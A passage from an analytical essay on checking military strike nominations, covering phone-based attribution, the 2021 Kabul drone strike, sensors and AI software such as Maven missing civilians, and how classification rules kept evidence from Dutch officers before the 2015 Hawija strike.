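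The sample also could not show who would be holding the phone on the day of a strike. One officer told Abraham that people in wartime change phones all the time, losing them or giving them to a friend or a wife. He said no automatic method of matching numbers to people was completely reliable. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), another source said that officers normally checked only that the target was male. That check would catch a phone passed to a wife but miss one passed to a son or brother.

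The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The military and the officers may disagree partly about what to call the system. But they also contradict each other on whether anyone carried out the independent examinations, and the military has not released records that would settle it.

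### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The best-documented mistake of this kind, a US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, did not depend on an algorithm. Three days earlier, during the American evacuation, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, and US forces expected another attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led US Central Command, told reporters that they received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. One recurring detail was a white Toyota Corolla. As many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, and at 8:52 on the morning of the strike a white Corolla pulled up.

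Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who had worked since 2006 for Nutrition and Education International, a Californian aid group. The table combines the timeline from U.S. Central Command (2021) with a New York Times reconstruction, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, and Just Security's critique of the targeting methods, *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

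| Time | What US forces saw | How they read it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men get out at the compound and receive a bag | A pickup at an ISIS-K house, with a bag like one used in the airport attack | Probably Ahmadi collecting his boss's laptop |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A match with a new report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | Ahmadi and colleagues at the aid group's office |
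| 12:11 | The car stops at an office building for over an hour | Another stop on a suspicious route | Staff asking the police for permission to hand out food |
| After 2:00 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Containers of water for Ahmadi's family |
| 4:51 | A man walks up to the car in a courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin greeting him at home |

At 4:53 a Hellfire missile hit the car at the driver's home. It killed Ahmadi and nine of his relatives, seven of them children, whom the operators had not noticed in the courtyard. The commander chose that moment because the car was stationary and only about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day.

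American officials told The New York Times that they did not know who the driver was when they fired. The strike was formally an act of self-defence, but it worked much like a signature strike, because the case against the driver consisted of his car, his stops and what he carried. Officials also described intercepted messages between the car and the suspected safe house that directed the car to several places. Ahmadi's boss had phoned him at about 8:45 to ask him to pick up the laptop. Nobody has said publicly whether that call was among the intercepts.

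Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021 and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a one-page summary of his classified report, blames execution errors combined with "confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Said had no reason to question the intelligence itself, but thought the inference that it referred to "that house, and that car" was probably wrong. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reports his statement that the forces never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for.

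Whether the house was an ISIS-K location is still disputed. McKenzie insisted that it definitely was, saying that rockets came from it the next day. The Times reporters thought that the first stop might have been the home of the aid group's country director, whose family had lived there for 40 years. That home was near the place where someone fired the rockets from a Corolla. Both accounts are consistent with intelligence that was right about the neighbourhood but wrong about the house.

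Once the people watching suspected the car, later sightings added far less evidence than they seemed to. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, and a commuter who carries bags, stops at offices and takes water home behaves much as this driver did. Each sighting felt like confirmation because the people watching already believed the first one. This was the same mistake as letting an image analyst read the transcript before watching the video, and they repeated it for eight hours.

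Evidence against the identification was available. McKenzie himself said that some of the intelligence conflicted with what the drones were showing. The car belonged to the aid group, as its president later confirmed in Michigan Public's *Reports* (2021). It reached the group's office at 9:35 a.m., which left more than seven hours to find out who occupied the building, but nobody in the strike cell seems to have done so. Either US forces had no adequate list of such places after 20 years in Kabul, or the cell was not using the list they had. One might also have expected a man planning to bomb the airport to go there at some point instead of driving his colleagues to and from work, though a careful bomber might drive colleagues as cover.

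McKenzie argued that the threat was real and that his forces lacked the time to study the driver's daily routine. That is fair, and if the car had held a bomb, another hour's delay could have killed many people. But he also said that it "was not a rushed strike", and looking up an address does not take days. The political scientist Micah Zenko told The Intercept that people who are primed to look for a car bomb and then have little time are prone to mental shortcuts. Time pressure makes a quick outside check more valuable, because the people watching are less likely to catch their own mistakes.

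The military nearly recorded the strike as a success. The operators saw a large fireball after the missile hit and took it for exploding bomb material, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". Investigators later concluded that a propane tank had most likely caused the fireball. The military admitted its mistake only after reporters had visited the house and obtained the office's security video. In December a Pentagon spokesman said he did not expect anyone to be held personally accountable.

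### Checks that don't depend on the phone

More data from the same handset can refine its location and pattern of use, but it can't show that the man holding it is the man in the file. In the case of the house by the mill, a reviewer has several ways to check this using evidence that doesn't come from the handset.

A linguist can compare the voice on the call with a recording of the commander. The recording has to come from a source other than this phone, such as a speech or a broadcast. Otherwise, the linguist only confirms that the same person used the phone twice. The call has to be clear enough to compare, and it has to be recent, because identifying a voice in March doesn't show who has the phone in June.

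Seeing the man is better still, if the observer can recognise him. This requires a photograph identified as the commander's by something other than the phone, and a camera or a person close enough to see a face. Drone video of an adult male at the phone's location doesn't show who he is. Someone who knows the commander could also say whether he lives there, provided that person wasn't the source of the phone number and can answer safely.

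A reviewer can look for a time when the man and the phone were apart, rather than for another match. If the commander appeared at a funeral across the province while the phone was at the mill, somebody else had it. One firm contradiction like this outweighs many days on which the two could have been together. The check requires a reliably dated sighting and an analyst willing to search for one.

The other candidates should also be named. The matching software scored the commander barely above his brother, so a reviewer should ask what evidence would fit one of them and not the other. Answering that requires the full list of scores, household records or local knowledge, and someone who can interpret them. If no evidence distinguishes the brothers, the attribution should identify only the household, as it did in the Swiss experiment.

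Addresses and vehicles are quicker to check. The strike cell in Kabul needed a current register of aid offices, clinics and similar places, searchable by coordinates, and a telephone number for someone who could say whose car it was. Contacting an occupant can warn a real target, so the register has to be compiled beforehand. It won't list every civilian building, so a building's absence from it is not evidence against the people inside.

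Said recommended procedures against confirmation bias and proposed red-teaming, which means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing view. One version would give the video to an analyst who has not been told who the suspect is and ask for a plain description. A description such as "Four men put containers in a car" allows for the possibility that the containers hold water. This requires a spare analyst outside the strike cell, with access to the live feed and a way to stop the strike, which is hard to arrange on a busy day.

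The legal inference needs evidence of conduct, such as orders the man gave or a weapon he moved, which even a perfect identification doesn't provide. Where none of these checks is possible, the nomination should at least describe its target accurately, as "the current user of this phone". The approver then has to decide whether the force may attack that person without knowing who they are.

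## Asking which civilians the system failed to detect

A nomination can identify the right man at the right address and still lead to the deaths of people nobody knew were there. The reviewer can question a false positive because its label appears on the screen, but sees nothing to question when the software misses a child asleep in a back room. The reviewer can only ask how thorough the search was and how often similar searches miss someone.

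### How people go unseen

Some civilians went undetected because no sensor was observing them. During the air war against Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, surveillance drones were scarce and needed for many other tasks. The RAND Corporation's *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), an assessment ordered by Congress, found that intelligence staff often put understanding the enemy ahead of understanding the civilian population.

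A camera's view may also be too narrow. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes a 2017 strike at a funeral in Mosul that injured two civilians. Two aircraft were filming, but both had zoomed in on the target because he was important. In more than half of the cases where the military accepted that it had harmed civilians, someone had entered the target area after the weapon was on its way.

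Roofs, trees and awnings hide people from above. In June 2016, a strike on an ISIS fighter riding a motorcycle near Mosul University killed five civilians. One was under a fruit stall's blue tarpaulin, one was under the awning of an ice-cream shop, one was in a courtyard full of trees, and a father and daughter were in a car. The military reported only two injured civilians, both of whom had been visible in the video before the strike.

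Ordinary cameras do not work in darkness or through cloud. Maven also uses radar and infrared, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of a 2024 Bloomberg report. But an infrared camera cannot show how many people are asleep under a concrete roof.

Analysts may not watch an area for long enough. Khan found that they sometimes relied on "collateral scans" as short as 11 seconds to decide that an area had no civilians. Watching for longer helps only if people come outdoors during that time. Families slept through the day during Ramadan, stayed inside in the summer heat, and gathered in one house when the fighting came close. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) notes that planners relied on flawed theories of daily life that took little account of such habits. A foreign analyst can also get the calendar wrong. The school in Minab was open on a Saturday, which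 AP notes is a school day in Iran.

Other misses happen inside the software. A detection model is good at finding the kinds of objects that were common in its training images. If nearly all the people in those images are walking on open ground, the model may miss someone lying under a blanket on a roof. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, writes that developers need many labelled images, including unusual cases and images without the object, but that security classification rules routinely keep them from the data they need. Pierson was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs the imagery side of Maven.

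The model also gives each possible detection a score, and the display usually leaves out those below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a shape on the roof scores 0.4 as a person, the reviewer will never see it. Lowering the threshold would reveal more people, but it would also mislabel more goats and water tanks as people. A high threshold makes sense in a search for targets, where a false alarm can get somebody killed. The threshold should be much lower in a search for civilians, because missing one can be fatal, so software that uses the same threshold for both searches is badly set for at least one of them.

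People can also see civilians and fail to report them. In February 2017, an American aircraft killed seven people in Mosul when it struck a family's car that the strike team had mistaken for a car bomb. The video showed bystanders on the pavement, but nobody mentioned them in the chat messages before the strike.

### What a blank map means

American strike teams use a "slant" to report the people they see, so 4/1/3 means four men, one woman and three children. A slant of 0/0/0 would mean that the team saw nobody, but the approver could not tell from it how long the team looked or how much of the building they could see.

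Maps can hide the same difference. Maven draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike places such as schools and hospitals. On such a map, an ordinary house would be unmarked whether analysts had watched it for a week without seeing a civilian or nobody had watched it at all.

To work out what a blank is worth, a reviewer needs two numbers. Let p be the probability that civilians are present before anyone looks, and let d be the detection rate, meaning the chance that the search finds at least one civilian if any are there. If the search never reports civilians in an empty building, then:

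P(civilians present, given none detected) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose p is 60 per cent and d is 40 per cent. Of every 100 buildings, 60 would contain civilians, and the search would find them in 24 and miss them in 36. It would also find nobody in the 40 empty buildings. So of the 76 buildings where the search found nobody, 36 would have civilians inside, a probability of about 47 per cent.

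The table keeps the 60 per cent starting point and changes only the search. The detection rates are invented.

| What is behind the blank | Detection rate | Chance that civilians are present |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked | 0% | 60% |
| A scan lasting a few seconds | 5% | 59% |
| The search in the example | 40% | 47% |
| A long watch with several kinds of sensor | 90% | 13% |

To get the chance below 5 per cent, the search would need a detection rate of about 96.5 per cent. A second search helps only if it could find people the first one missed. If each search has a 40 per cent detection rate and their misses are independent, finding no one both times reduces the chance to about 35 per cent. But if the first drone missed a family because they were indoors, and they are still indoors when the second drone arrives, the chance stays close to 47 per cent.

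False alarms make a blank result slightly less reassuring, because some empty buildings no longer appear blank. If the search wrongly reports civilians in 10 per cent of empty buildings, the last term becomes 0.4 × 0.9, and the probability that a building with a blank result contains civilians rises from 47 to 50 per cent.

The prior probability that civilians are present matters more. If the system detects no civilians and its detection rate is 40 per cent, a prior of 40 per cent leaves a 29 per cent chance that they are there, and a prior of 80 per cent leaves a 71 per cent chance. A reviewer can estimate the prior from the type of building, the time of day and where displaced people have been going, but the estimate is easy to get wrong. In June 2015, planners preparing a strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, identified a shed as the nearest concern, and their model predicted no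 civilian deaths. Displaced families had moved into abandoned houses in the industrial zone. The strike set off explosives in the factory, and as many as 70 people died.

Commanders also have to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and a blank should not count as zero. If there is a 47 per cent chance that a household of five occupies the house by the mill, and otherwise the house is empty, the expected number of people is about 2.4. The real number would be five or none, so the approver should see both the probability and the size of the household.

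### What investigators found on the ground

The best evidence on how often these misses happen comes from visits to bombed sites. Khan obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged 216 of them credible, meaning its strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. New York Times reporters visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact impact site and spoke to survivors or witnesses.

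According to the Pentagon's files, failure to detect civilians contributed to about a fifth of the cases. At the sites reporters visited, it accounted for 37 per cent of the credible cases and nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. The difference would make sense if assessors relied on the same kind of video as the strike team. People the camera missed under a roof before the strike were still hidden under rubble afterwards. Investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 assessments and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

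These percentages are imprecise. The reporters could study only places they could reach and identify, and 37 per cent of 35 cases is only 13. A few very deadly strikes probably account for much of the three-quarters figure. One was in July 2016 at Tokhar, a Syrian hamlet, where American forces bombed what they thought were ISIS staging areas and reported killing 85 fighters. The military later concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among them. The reporters documented more than 120 dead civilians. For a month, about 200 villagers had sheltered every night in four houses far from the front. They found the drones overhead reassuring because they assumed the Americans could see them.

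The RAND study drew on more than 80 interviews and a random sample from over 3,000 military documents. It cites earlier research on Afghanistan in 2010, which found that aerial video had missed civilian casualties in 19 of the 21 cases where ground investigators later found them. If the detection rate was only 2 in 21, video showing no civilian casualties would reduce a 60 per cent suspicion of civilian deaths only to 58 per cent. The true rate may have been higher, because commanders had less reason to send a ground team when the video already showed casualties. An approver also needs to know whether living civilians are present before a strike, and the figure covers only the detection of casualties afterwards.

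RAND also discusses a Joint Staff review of 191 credible incidents. American military sources had helped to identify all but 23 of them, but reports from outsiders accounted for 58 per cent of the casualties identified in the period. If both figures cover the same incidents, the average incident that only outsiders reported involved about ten times as many casualties as the others. RAND explains that the military is good at noticing one or two people in the open or in a vehicle, but much worse at noticing deaths inside buildings, where more people tend to die together.

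Airwars and other outside groups have consistently counted more deaths than the military has. The table uses figures from RAND.

| Place and period | US military or coalition count | Outside count |
|---|---|---|
| Raqqa, 2017 | 240 casualties, including 178 deaths | 774 to 1,600 casualties (Airwars, Amnesty International and others) |
| Syria, 2019 | 21 deaths | 490 to 1,118 deaths (Airwars) |
| Afghanistan, 2019 | 108 deaths | 559 deaths (United Nations mission) |

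Civilians whom sensors missed may not account for the whole gap. Airwars works mainly from local news and social media and cannot see the military's strike logs, so it may blame the wrong air force or count a fighter as a civilian. The military has the logs, but one American operator told RAND that they were missing data and that nobody could tell how much. Khan's comparison is cleaner because it covers strikes for which the military had already accepted responsibility. Where no outside group had investigated on the ground first, Khan's count of deaths and injuries was nearly double the official one.

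The way the military judged reports of civilian deaths also widened the gap. RAND found that when a strike had hit a building and the video was inconclusive, assessors often rejected the report. They did this in March 2017 after a strike on a school in Raqqa, Syria, that they believed held 30 ISIS fighters. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission then interviewed local people and learned that civilians had been living in the school and that few had survived. The military had first treated the inconclusive video as evidence that no civilians were there, but it later changed its finding.

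A Central Command spokesman told Khan that ISIS fighters lived among civilians, often used them as shields and made every strike harder to plan. In a separate study of Raqqa, RAND blamed most of the harm on conditions on the ground and poor intelligence. It did not accuse the coalition of breaking the law of war, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022). The spokesman's point is fair, but it also means that a building is more likely to contain civilians, so the approver should be less reassured when the system detects none.

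### How accurate Maven has been

People watching video made most of the misses in the casualty files. Published figures for Maven's recognition software are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80 per cent accuracy in recognising people, vehicles and buildings a week after the first combat trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, reports that special operators who used the software early on in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after it began to help them.

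Bloomberg published the best-known comparison in 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Its training data came mostly from deserts, and its success rate fell elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30 per cent success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

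These numbers are out of date, because developers have since retrained the models many times and computer vision has improved a great deal. But officials' later figures measure speed and volume rather than accuracy. NGA's director told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent, partly because of work on the models' accuracy. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 per cent more imagery in a year. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA describes the accuracy as high, and Pierson considers the technology mature. No public comparison with human analysts seems to have appeared since the one from 2024, so a reviewer should ask for the current test results rather than assume that accuracy is still 60 per cent or is now close to 100.

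The reviewer should also ask what "accuracy" means. A model that labels only the 10 clearest of 100 people, and labels all 10 correctly, is 100 per cent accurate in one sense but has missed 90 people. The formula for a blank map needs the share of people found, so the reviewer cannot use a score for recognising tanks or launchers, or a score for recognising people in a different kind of terrain.

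### Estimating what nobody saw

Testers can measure misses directly by placing a known number of people, dummies or vehicles and counting how many the system finds. If they put 50 volunteers in the open and 50 indoors, and the system finds 40 of the first group and 2 of the second, its overall detection rate is 42 per cent. But an approver considering a house at night needs the indoor figure of 4 per cent. The test also has to be large, because a system that finds all 20 people in a test could still have a true miss rate of about 14 per cent.

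Ground surveys measure how often the system fails to detect civilians under real conditions. Investigators visit a site, establish who was there, and compare that with what the sensors recorded. They should choose at least some sites at random, because if they go only where somebody has complained, they will learn nothing about strikes that left nobody to complain. Surveys are slow, often dangerous, and usually too late to protect the people at the site, but they give later approvers a realistic detection rate.

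A third method can work before a strike, with two observers who search the same area without seeing each other's results. Suppose the first finds 20 people and the second finds 15, and 10 people appear on both lists. The second observer found 10 of the first observer's 20, which suggests that the second observer finds about half of the people who are there. If 15 is half of the total, the total is about 30:

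20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Between them, the observers saw 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different people, so they both missed about 5. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough, and the true total could plausibly be from 26 to about 40. The observers also have to match their lists correctly. If they record the same woman as two different people, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

A more serious problem arises when both observers use the same imagery. Suppose there are 50 people in the area, 20 of them indoors. Two analysts studying the same drone video could produce the lists above and estimate a total of 30. That would be right for the people outdoors but would leave out the 20 indoors, whom neither analyst could see. Even outdoors, both analysts will tend to notice the man crossing an empty road and overlook the child in the shade. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance,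 which makes each analyst look more thorough than they are and pushes the estimate down.

The second observer should therefore be able to see what the first cannot. A resident who knows which families have stayed is much better than another analyst watching the same video. A second detection model trained on the same images may add little. When only one source of imagery exists, the reviewer should treat the estimate of civilians present as a minimum.

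### The case for more sensors and AI

Much of this evidence supports using software to help look more widely. People also miss things, especially when they are tired from watching video all day. Kraus describes a live American raid in which a Maven algorithm detected somebody hiding in bushes whom every human screener had overlooked. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that the software began to detect people whom screeners had not seen.

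Software can help even if it is worse than the analysts on average. If we treat the 2024 figures as detection rates, the software misses 40 out of 100 objects and the analysts miss 16. If their misses are independent, both miss only about 6 of the same objects. If the software finds only things that the analysts would also have found, 16 are still missed. The person in the bushes is evidence that the software can find people the analysts miss, but one case cannot show how often this happens. Where no analyst is available to watch the video, software that detects 60 per cent of the objects is far better than having no one watch it.

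There is also evidence that operators can spare civilians they see. Before a strike in Mosul in March 2017, operators twice called off a weapon release because civilians had entered the frame. They went ahead on a later attempt, and shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart. Wider views and more aircraft would give crews more chances to stop a strike.

One member of the Maven team has claimed that the ten people killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if Google's withdrawal had not delayed the project. Software might have spotted the children in the courtyard, but it would also have had to avoid the strike team's mistake about the driver, and nobody has shown that it would have.

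A Google engineer who opposed the company's involvement complained that people always promise AI will save lives without saying how. Kraus answers that AI can quickly spot civilians whom humans would miss, but concedes that its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead to more strikes. If better detection halves the number of unseen civilians per strike but the number of strikes triples, the total number of unseen civilians rises by half. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser who studied the casualty files, told Khan that the military had used its precision technologies to attack in places it would once have avoided, saying, "we don't use them to buy down risk for civilians."

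Much therefore depends on what commanders set the sensors and software to find. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022, that called for mapping where civilians were in real time. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Without a similar programme, a reviewer has to request a separate search for civilians, and a record of which parts of the area the sensors covered, when they covered them, and which rooms, courtyards and covered streets they could not see.

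## Finding out what secrecy rules keep from the approver

The record of what the sensors covered may sit in a system that the reviewer has no permission to open. This kind of disclosure gap is the hardest to close, because the person who holds the evidence may not be free to say that it exists. It helps to know which rule withheld the evidence, because different people can lift different rules.

### How evidence drops out of view

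Suppose that an allied country's listening post recorded the March call about the house by the mill. Any of these rules could keep the call from the approver:

| Rule | What it protects | What the approver can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance level, such as secret or top secret | Information that would do serious damage if it leaked, by limiting it to people the state has screened | Every document above the approver's level |
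| Compartment | One source or technique, by limiting it to a list of named people, whatever clearance others hold | The audio, and perhaps the fact that anyone can tap that network |
| Originator control (ORCON in US markings) | The collecting agency's say over who else may read or reuse its report | A report that a colleague has read but may not pass on |
| National-only marking (NOFORN in the US) | Methods and relationships that a state hides even from allies | Everything under the marking, even if the ally's own pilots will drop the bomb |
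| Sanitised summary, or "tearline" | The source, while the substance travels further | Who said it, how they knew and often when |

A tearline might summarize the call as "Reporting indicates that the commander uses the house." Its writer would probably also leave out the linguist's doubt about the word "boss" because they are thinking about what could expose the source, even though sharing that doubt would endanger nobody.

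Exposing a human source can get people killed. A man who said he had gathered information in the Iraqi town of Hawija under ISIS told Dutch investigators that he had to drive a quarter of an hour out of town to find a phone signal. ISIS caught one of his relatives making such a call and killed him. Exposing a technical source can also get people killed, because an armed group that learns somebody is listening to its phones changes them, and analysts lose their warnings of attacks. An agency may therefore have an excellent reason for refusing to explain a report, but it can give the same refusal when the report is weak.

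### What fusion does to a secret

A fused record normally takes the strictest marking of any item in it. If the call is top secret and the drone video is secret, the whole nomination becomes top secret, and an ally with a lower clearance sees neither. This protects the sensitive item but makes the record less useful to a coalition, so staff often remove that item and release the rest.

Even with the call removed, its influence remains in the image analyst's label and perhaps in the 87 per cent figure. An ally would see the video, the label and the figure, but not the call that connects them. Staff could recalculate the figure without the call, but an ally who saw it fall from 87 to 60 could tell that something important was missing.

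Sanitising also hides whether two conclusions come from one source. Suppose two allies each report that the commander uses the house. The same informant may have talked to both, or one ally may have rewritten the other's report. The reader gets two differently worded statements, without the dates and details that would reveal the overlap.

That uncertainty costs more than one might expect. Take the earlier figures, in which 1 per cent of the buildings are command posts and a source flags 80 per cent of command posts and 8 per cent of other buildings. Two independent reports would give a probability of 50 per cent, and two versions of one report would give 9 per cent. If the approver starts out thinking that a shared source and separate sources are equally likely, then:

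- P(both reports, given a command post) = ½ × 0.64 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.72
- P(both reports, given another building) = ½ × 0.0064 + ½ × 0.08 = 0.0432
- Odds = 1/99 × 0.72 ÷ 0.0432 ≈ 0.17, a probability of about 14 per cent

The answer is much closer to 9 per cent than to 50 because most false agreements come from a shared source. Even a 5 per cent chance of a shared source would lower the 50 per cent to 39. A reliable one-line assurance that the two reports have separate sources would multiply the odds by six without naming anybody.

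### What the Dutch knew about Hawija

Dutch pilots depended on conclusions of this kind during the air war against ISIS. On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed the car-bomb factory in Hawija, and the explosives stored there wrecked the industrial zone and parts of the neighbouring residential districts. The main account comes from an official inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), known as the Sorgdrager commission after its chair. The commission put the civilian death toll at 70 or more. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that did its own research in the town, puts it at 85 or more in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

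The coalition ran its strikes from an air operations centre in Qatar. One intelligence cell there was open to all partners, another to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and a third to Americans only. The Netherlands left two planning jobs at the centre unfilled because Dutch officers would not have had access to all the systems. The senior Dutch representative at US Central Command told the commission that he had agreed not to question any intelligence that partners showed him: "Intel was intel and we trusted each other." He also remembered a rule that every target needed at least three separate sources. Although Dutch officers could count the sources, the agreement kept them from asking whether those sources were really separate.

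American analysts had found the site in December 2014. They identified it as a car-bomb factory from four reports, but US officials blacked out the reports' origins in the papers that the commission read. The CIA agreed with the identification, based on four human sources. The identification could therefore rest on eight sources, on four if the reports came from the same people, or on fewer if some of those people were repeating one another. The analysts were evidently right that the site was a car-bomb factory.

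The CIA had also noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood". The Dutch officers who accepted the strike never saw that sentence. US officials blacked it out in the copy of their investigation that the Dutch defence ministry received in January 2016. The ministry first read it in a version released under American freedom-of-information law. When the Dutch minister asked in January 2020 for unclassified reports on the strike, her American counterpart refused, saying the Netherlands lacked "appropriate security clearances".

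The commission rejects the suspicion of some journalists and campaigners that the Americans deliberately kept a warning from their ally, because the sentence was Five Eyes material and the usual rules applied to it. It also thinks planners took the agencies' information into account when they replaced five heavy bombs with one heavy and five lighter ones, but it found no clear record of how they weighed the CIA's remark.

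Reading the note might have corrected one Dutch officer's belief that there were no homes within a few hundred metres. It would not have revealed the size of the explosives store, which the commission says the intelligence agencies had missed. Central Command's representatives said they'd had no information pointing to so large an explosion. The Dutch weren't given existing information about the neighbourhood, but the agencies seem never to have collected the information about the explosives, so no clearance could have given the Dutch access to it. Other missing facts were not secret. The commission says a well-prepared detachment should have known that people live as well as work in the industrial zones of Iraqi towns, and public information from the UN's migration agency showed that displaced people had fled to Hawija.

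*Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), the Dutch cabinet's response, quotes the commission's conclusions that the Netherlands relied completely on American intelligence, failed to build up its own, and knowingly took a risk by sending too few of the right people to Qatar. The cabinet accepted that it had taken more risk than necessary. It also argued that a country of that size will always depend on allies for intelligence, and that every state, including the Netherlands, hides its sources. Both points are fair, but neither explains why no Dutch analyst was in the room. In January 2026 the Dutch defence minister apologised in Iraq for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence", according to Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits “error” in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* (2026), though "incomplete" would have been a more accurate word than "inaccurate".

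### The officer with the red card

Each country that flew strikes for the coalition had a "red card" holder, an officer who could keep its aircraft out of a strike that broke the law of war or the country's own rules. The detachment commander in Jordan formally held the Dutch card and delegated it to two pilots in Qatar. The pilots could accept a strike if the official estimate predicted damage to nearby buildings but no civilian casualties. If it predicted casualties, they had to refuse or consult their superiors. Before Hawija, the Dutch had turned down a proposed attack on a chlorine gas plant in this way.

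A red card holder can also ask for changes. The first plan for Hawija set the attack for nine in the evening, when the Dutch officers expected people to be outside cooling off or walking home from a mosque. They refused to fly before midnight. The American planner objected, partly because he would have to reschedule a refuelling aircraft, but eventually agreed. The commission considers this a careful decision. It required some knowledge of summer evenings in Iraq but no secret intelligence.

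The two pilots could inspect the target package, tearlines from Five Eyes reports, and full-resolution images of targets that the Dutch might attack. Sometimes an American colleague let one of them read a document in a corner. One recalled that you could occasionally tell from the Americans' faces what they thought, but he did not learn which agency or source a claim came from. The commander in Jordan saw even less, because the Dutch had no secure link for sending images there from Qatar. He told the commission that if the Americans thought a target was good enough, the Netherlands would carry out the attack.

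Dutch ministers later assured parliament that the red card holder had consulted a lawyer, and that the pilots could still have called off the strike at the last moment. These were two of several national checks the strike had passed on paper, but neither could have worked. The lawyer was in Jordan, largely because of the Five Eyes restrictions in Qatar, and took no part in the decision. The pilots released their bombs in the dark from at least eight kilometres away, too far to make out details on the ground.

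Denmark and the Netherlands had the same right to refuse a mission, known as the red card, but the Danes had an intelligence officer whose job was to find reasons for using it. Denmark sent this officer to Qatar from the start, along with a red card holder and a lawyer. A senior Danish officer told the commission that when the Danes refused a mission, it was usually because their intelligence officer had judged the intelligence too poor. The commission found no sign in the available records that the Dutch played the red card during a strike, though they declined some targets beforehand.

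A later Dutch strike shows why a partner should at least ask for dates. In March 2016 Dutch aircraft hit a university building in Mosul and killed seven civilians. According to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*, the American intelligence behind the strike was seven weeks old, and the ISIS members it described had apparently left. Seven weeks was within the coalition's limit, which is still classified. A summary can often give an observation's approximate age without revealing who made it.

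### Security labels and allies who hold back

More multinational headquarters will face these problems as they adopt fusion software. NATO bought a version of Maven in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Members do not have to share their intelligence because they share the software, so the system still has to determine what each user may see.

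Machine-readable security labels help with this. Two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778, set out how to write a label and bind it to a piece of data. The label records the classification and any limits on who may receive the item, and software compares the label with the reader's clearance and nationality. If an ally may read only six of the seven items in a folder, it can then see those six instead of being denied the whole folder.

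A classification label shows who may read an item but not what the item came from. If an analyst writes a secret-level conclusion after hearing a top-secret call, the label can be correct and the reader still won't know about the call. One remedy would be to give each hidden source a random code that stays the same throughout one nomination. An ally who saw the same code behind two reports would know to count them once. The codes would have to change with every nomination, or somebody could collect them and work out what a source tends to know. They would also fail if two agencies had recruited the same man without knowing it and given him different codes.

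Allies also hold intelligence back because of what the recipient might do with it. In August 2015 the Netherlands adopted a written procedure for sharing tactical intelligence, meant to keep Dutch information from contributing to breaches of the law of war. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes illegal and did not want to be complicit. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the report false.

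A state may well be right to refuse help with strikes it believes are unlawful, but its refusal can make the remaining evidence look more one-sided than it is. Suppose an ally's aircraft had seen fishing nets on a boat that the nomination describes as a smuggler's. If the ally stops sharing everything about boats, the approver loses that sighting and can't tell from the record that anyone disagreed. An ally that withdraws could keep sharing information that suggests a target is civilian.

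### Four ways to handle a hidden source

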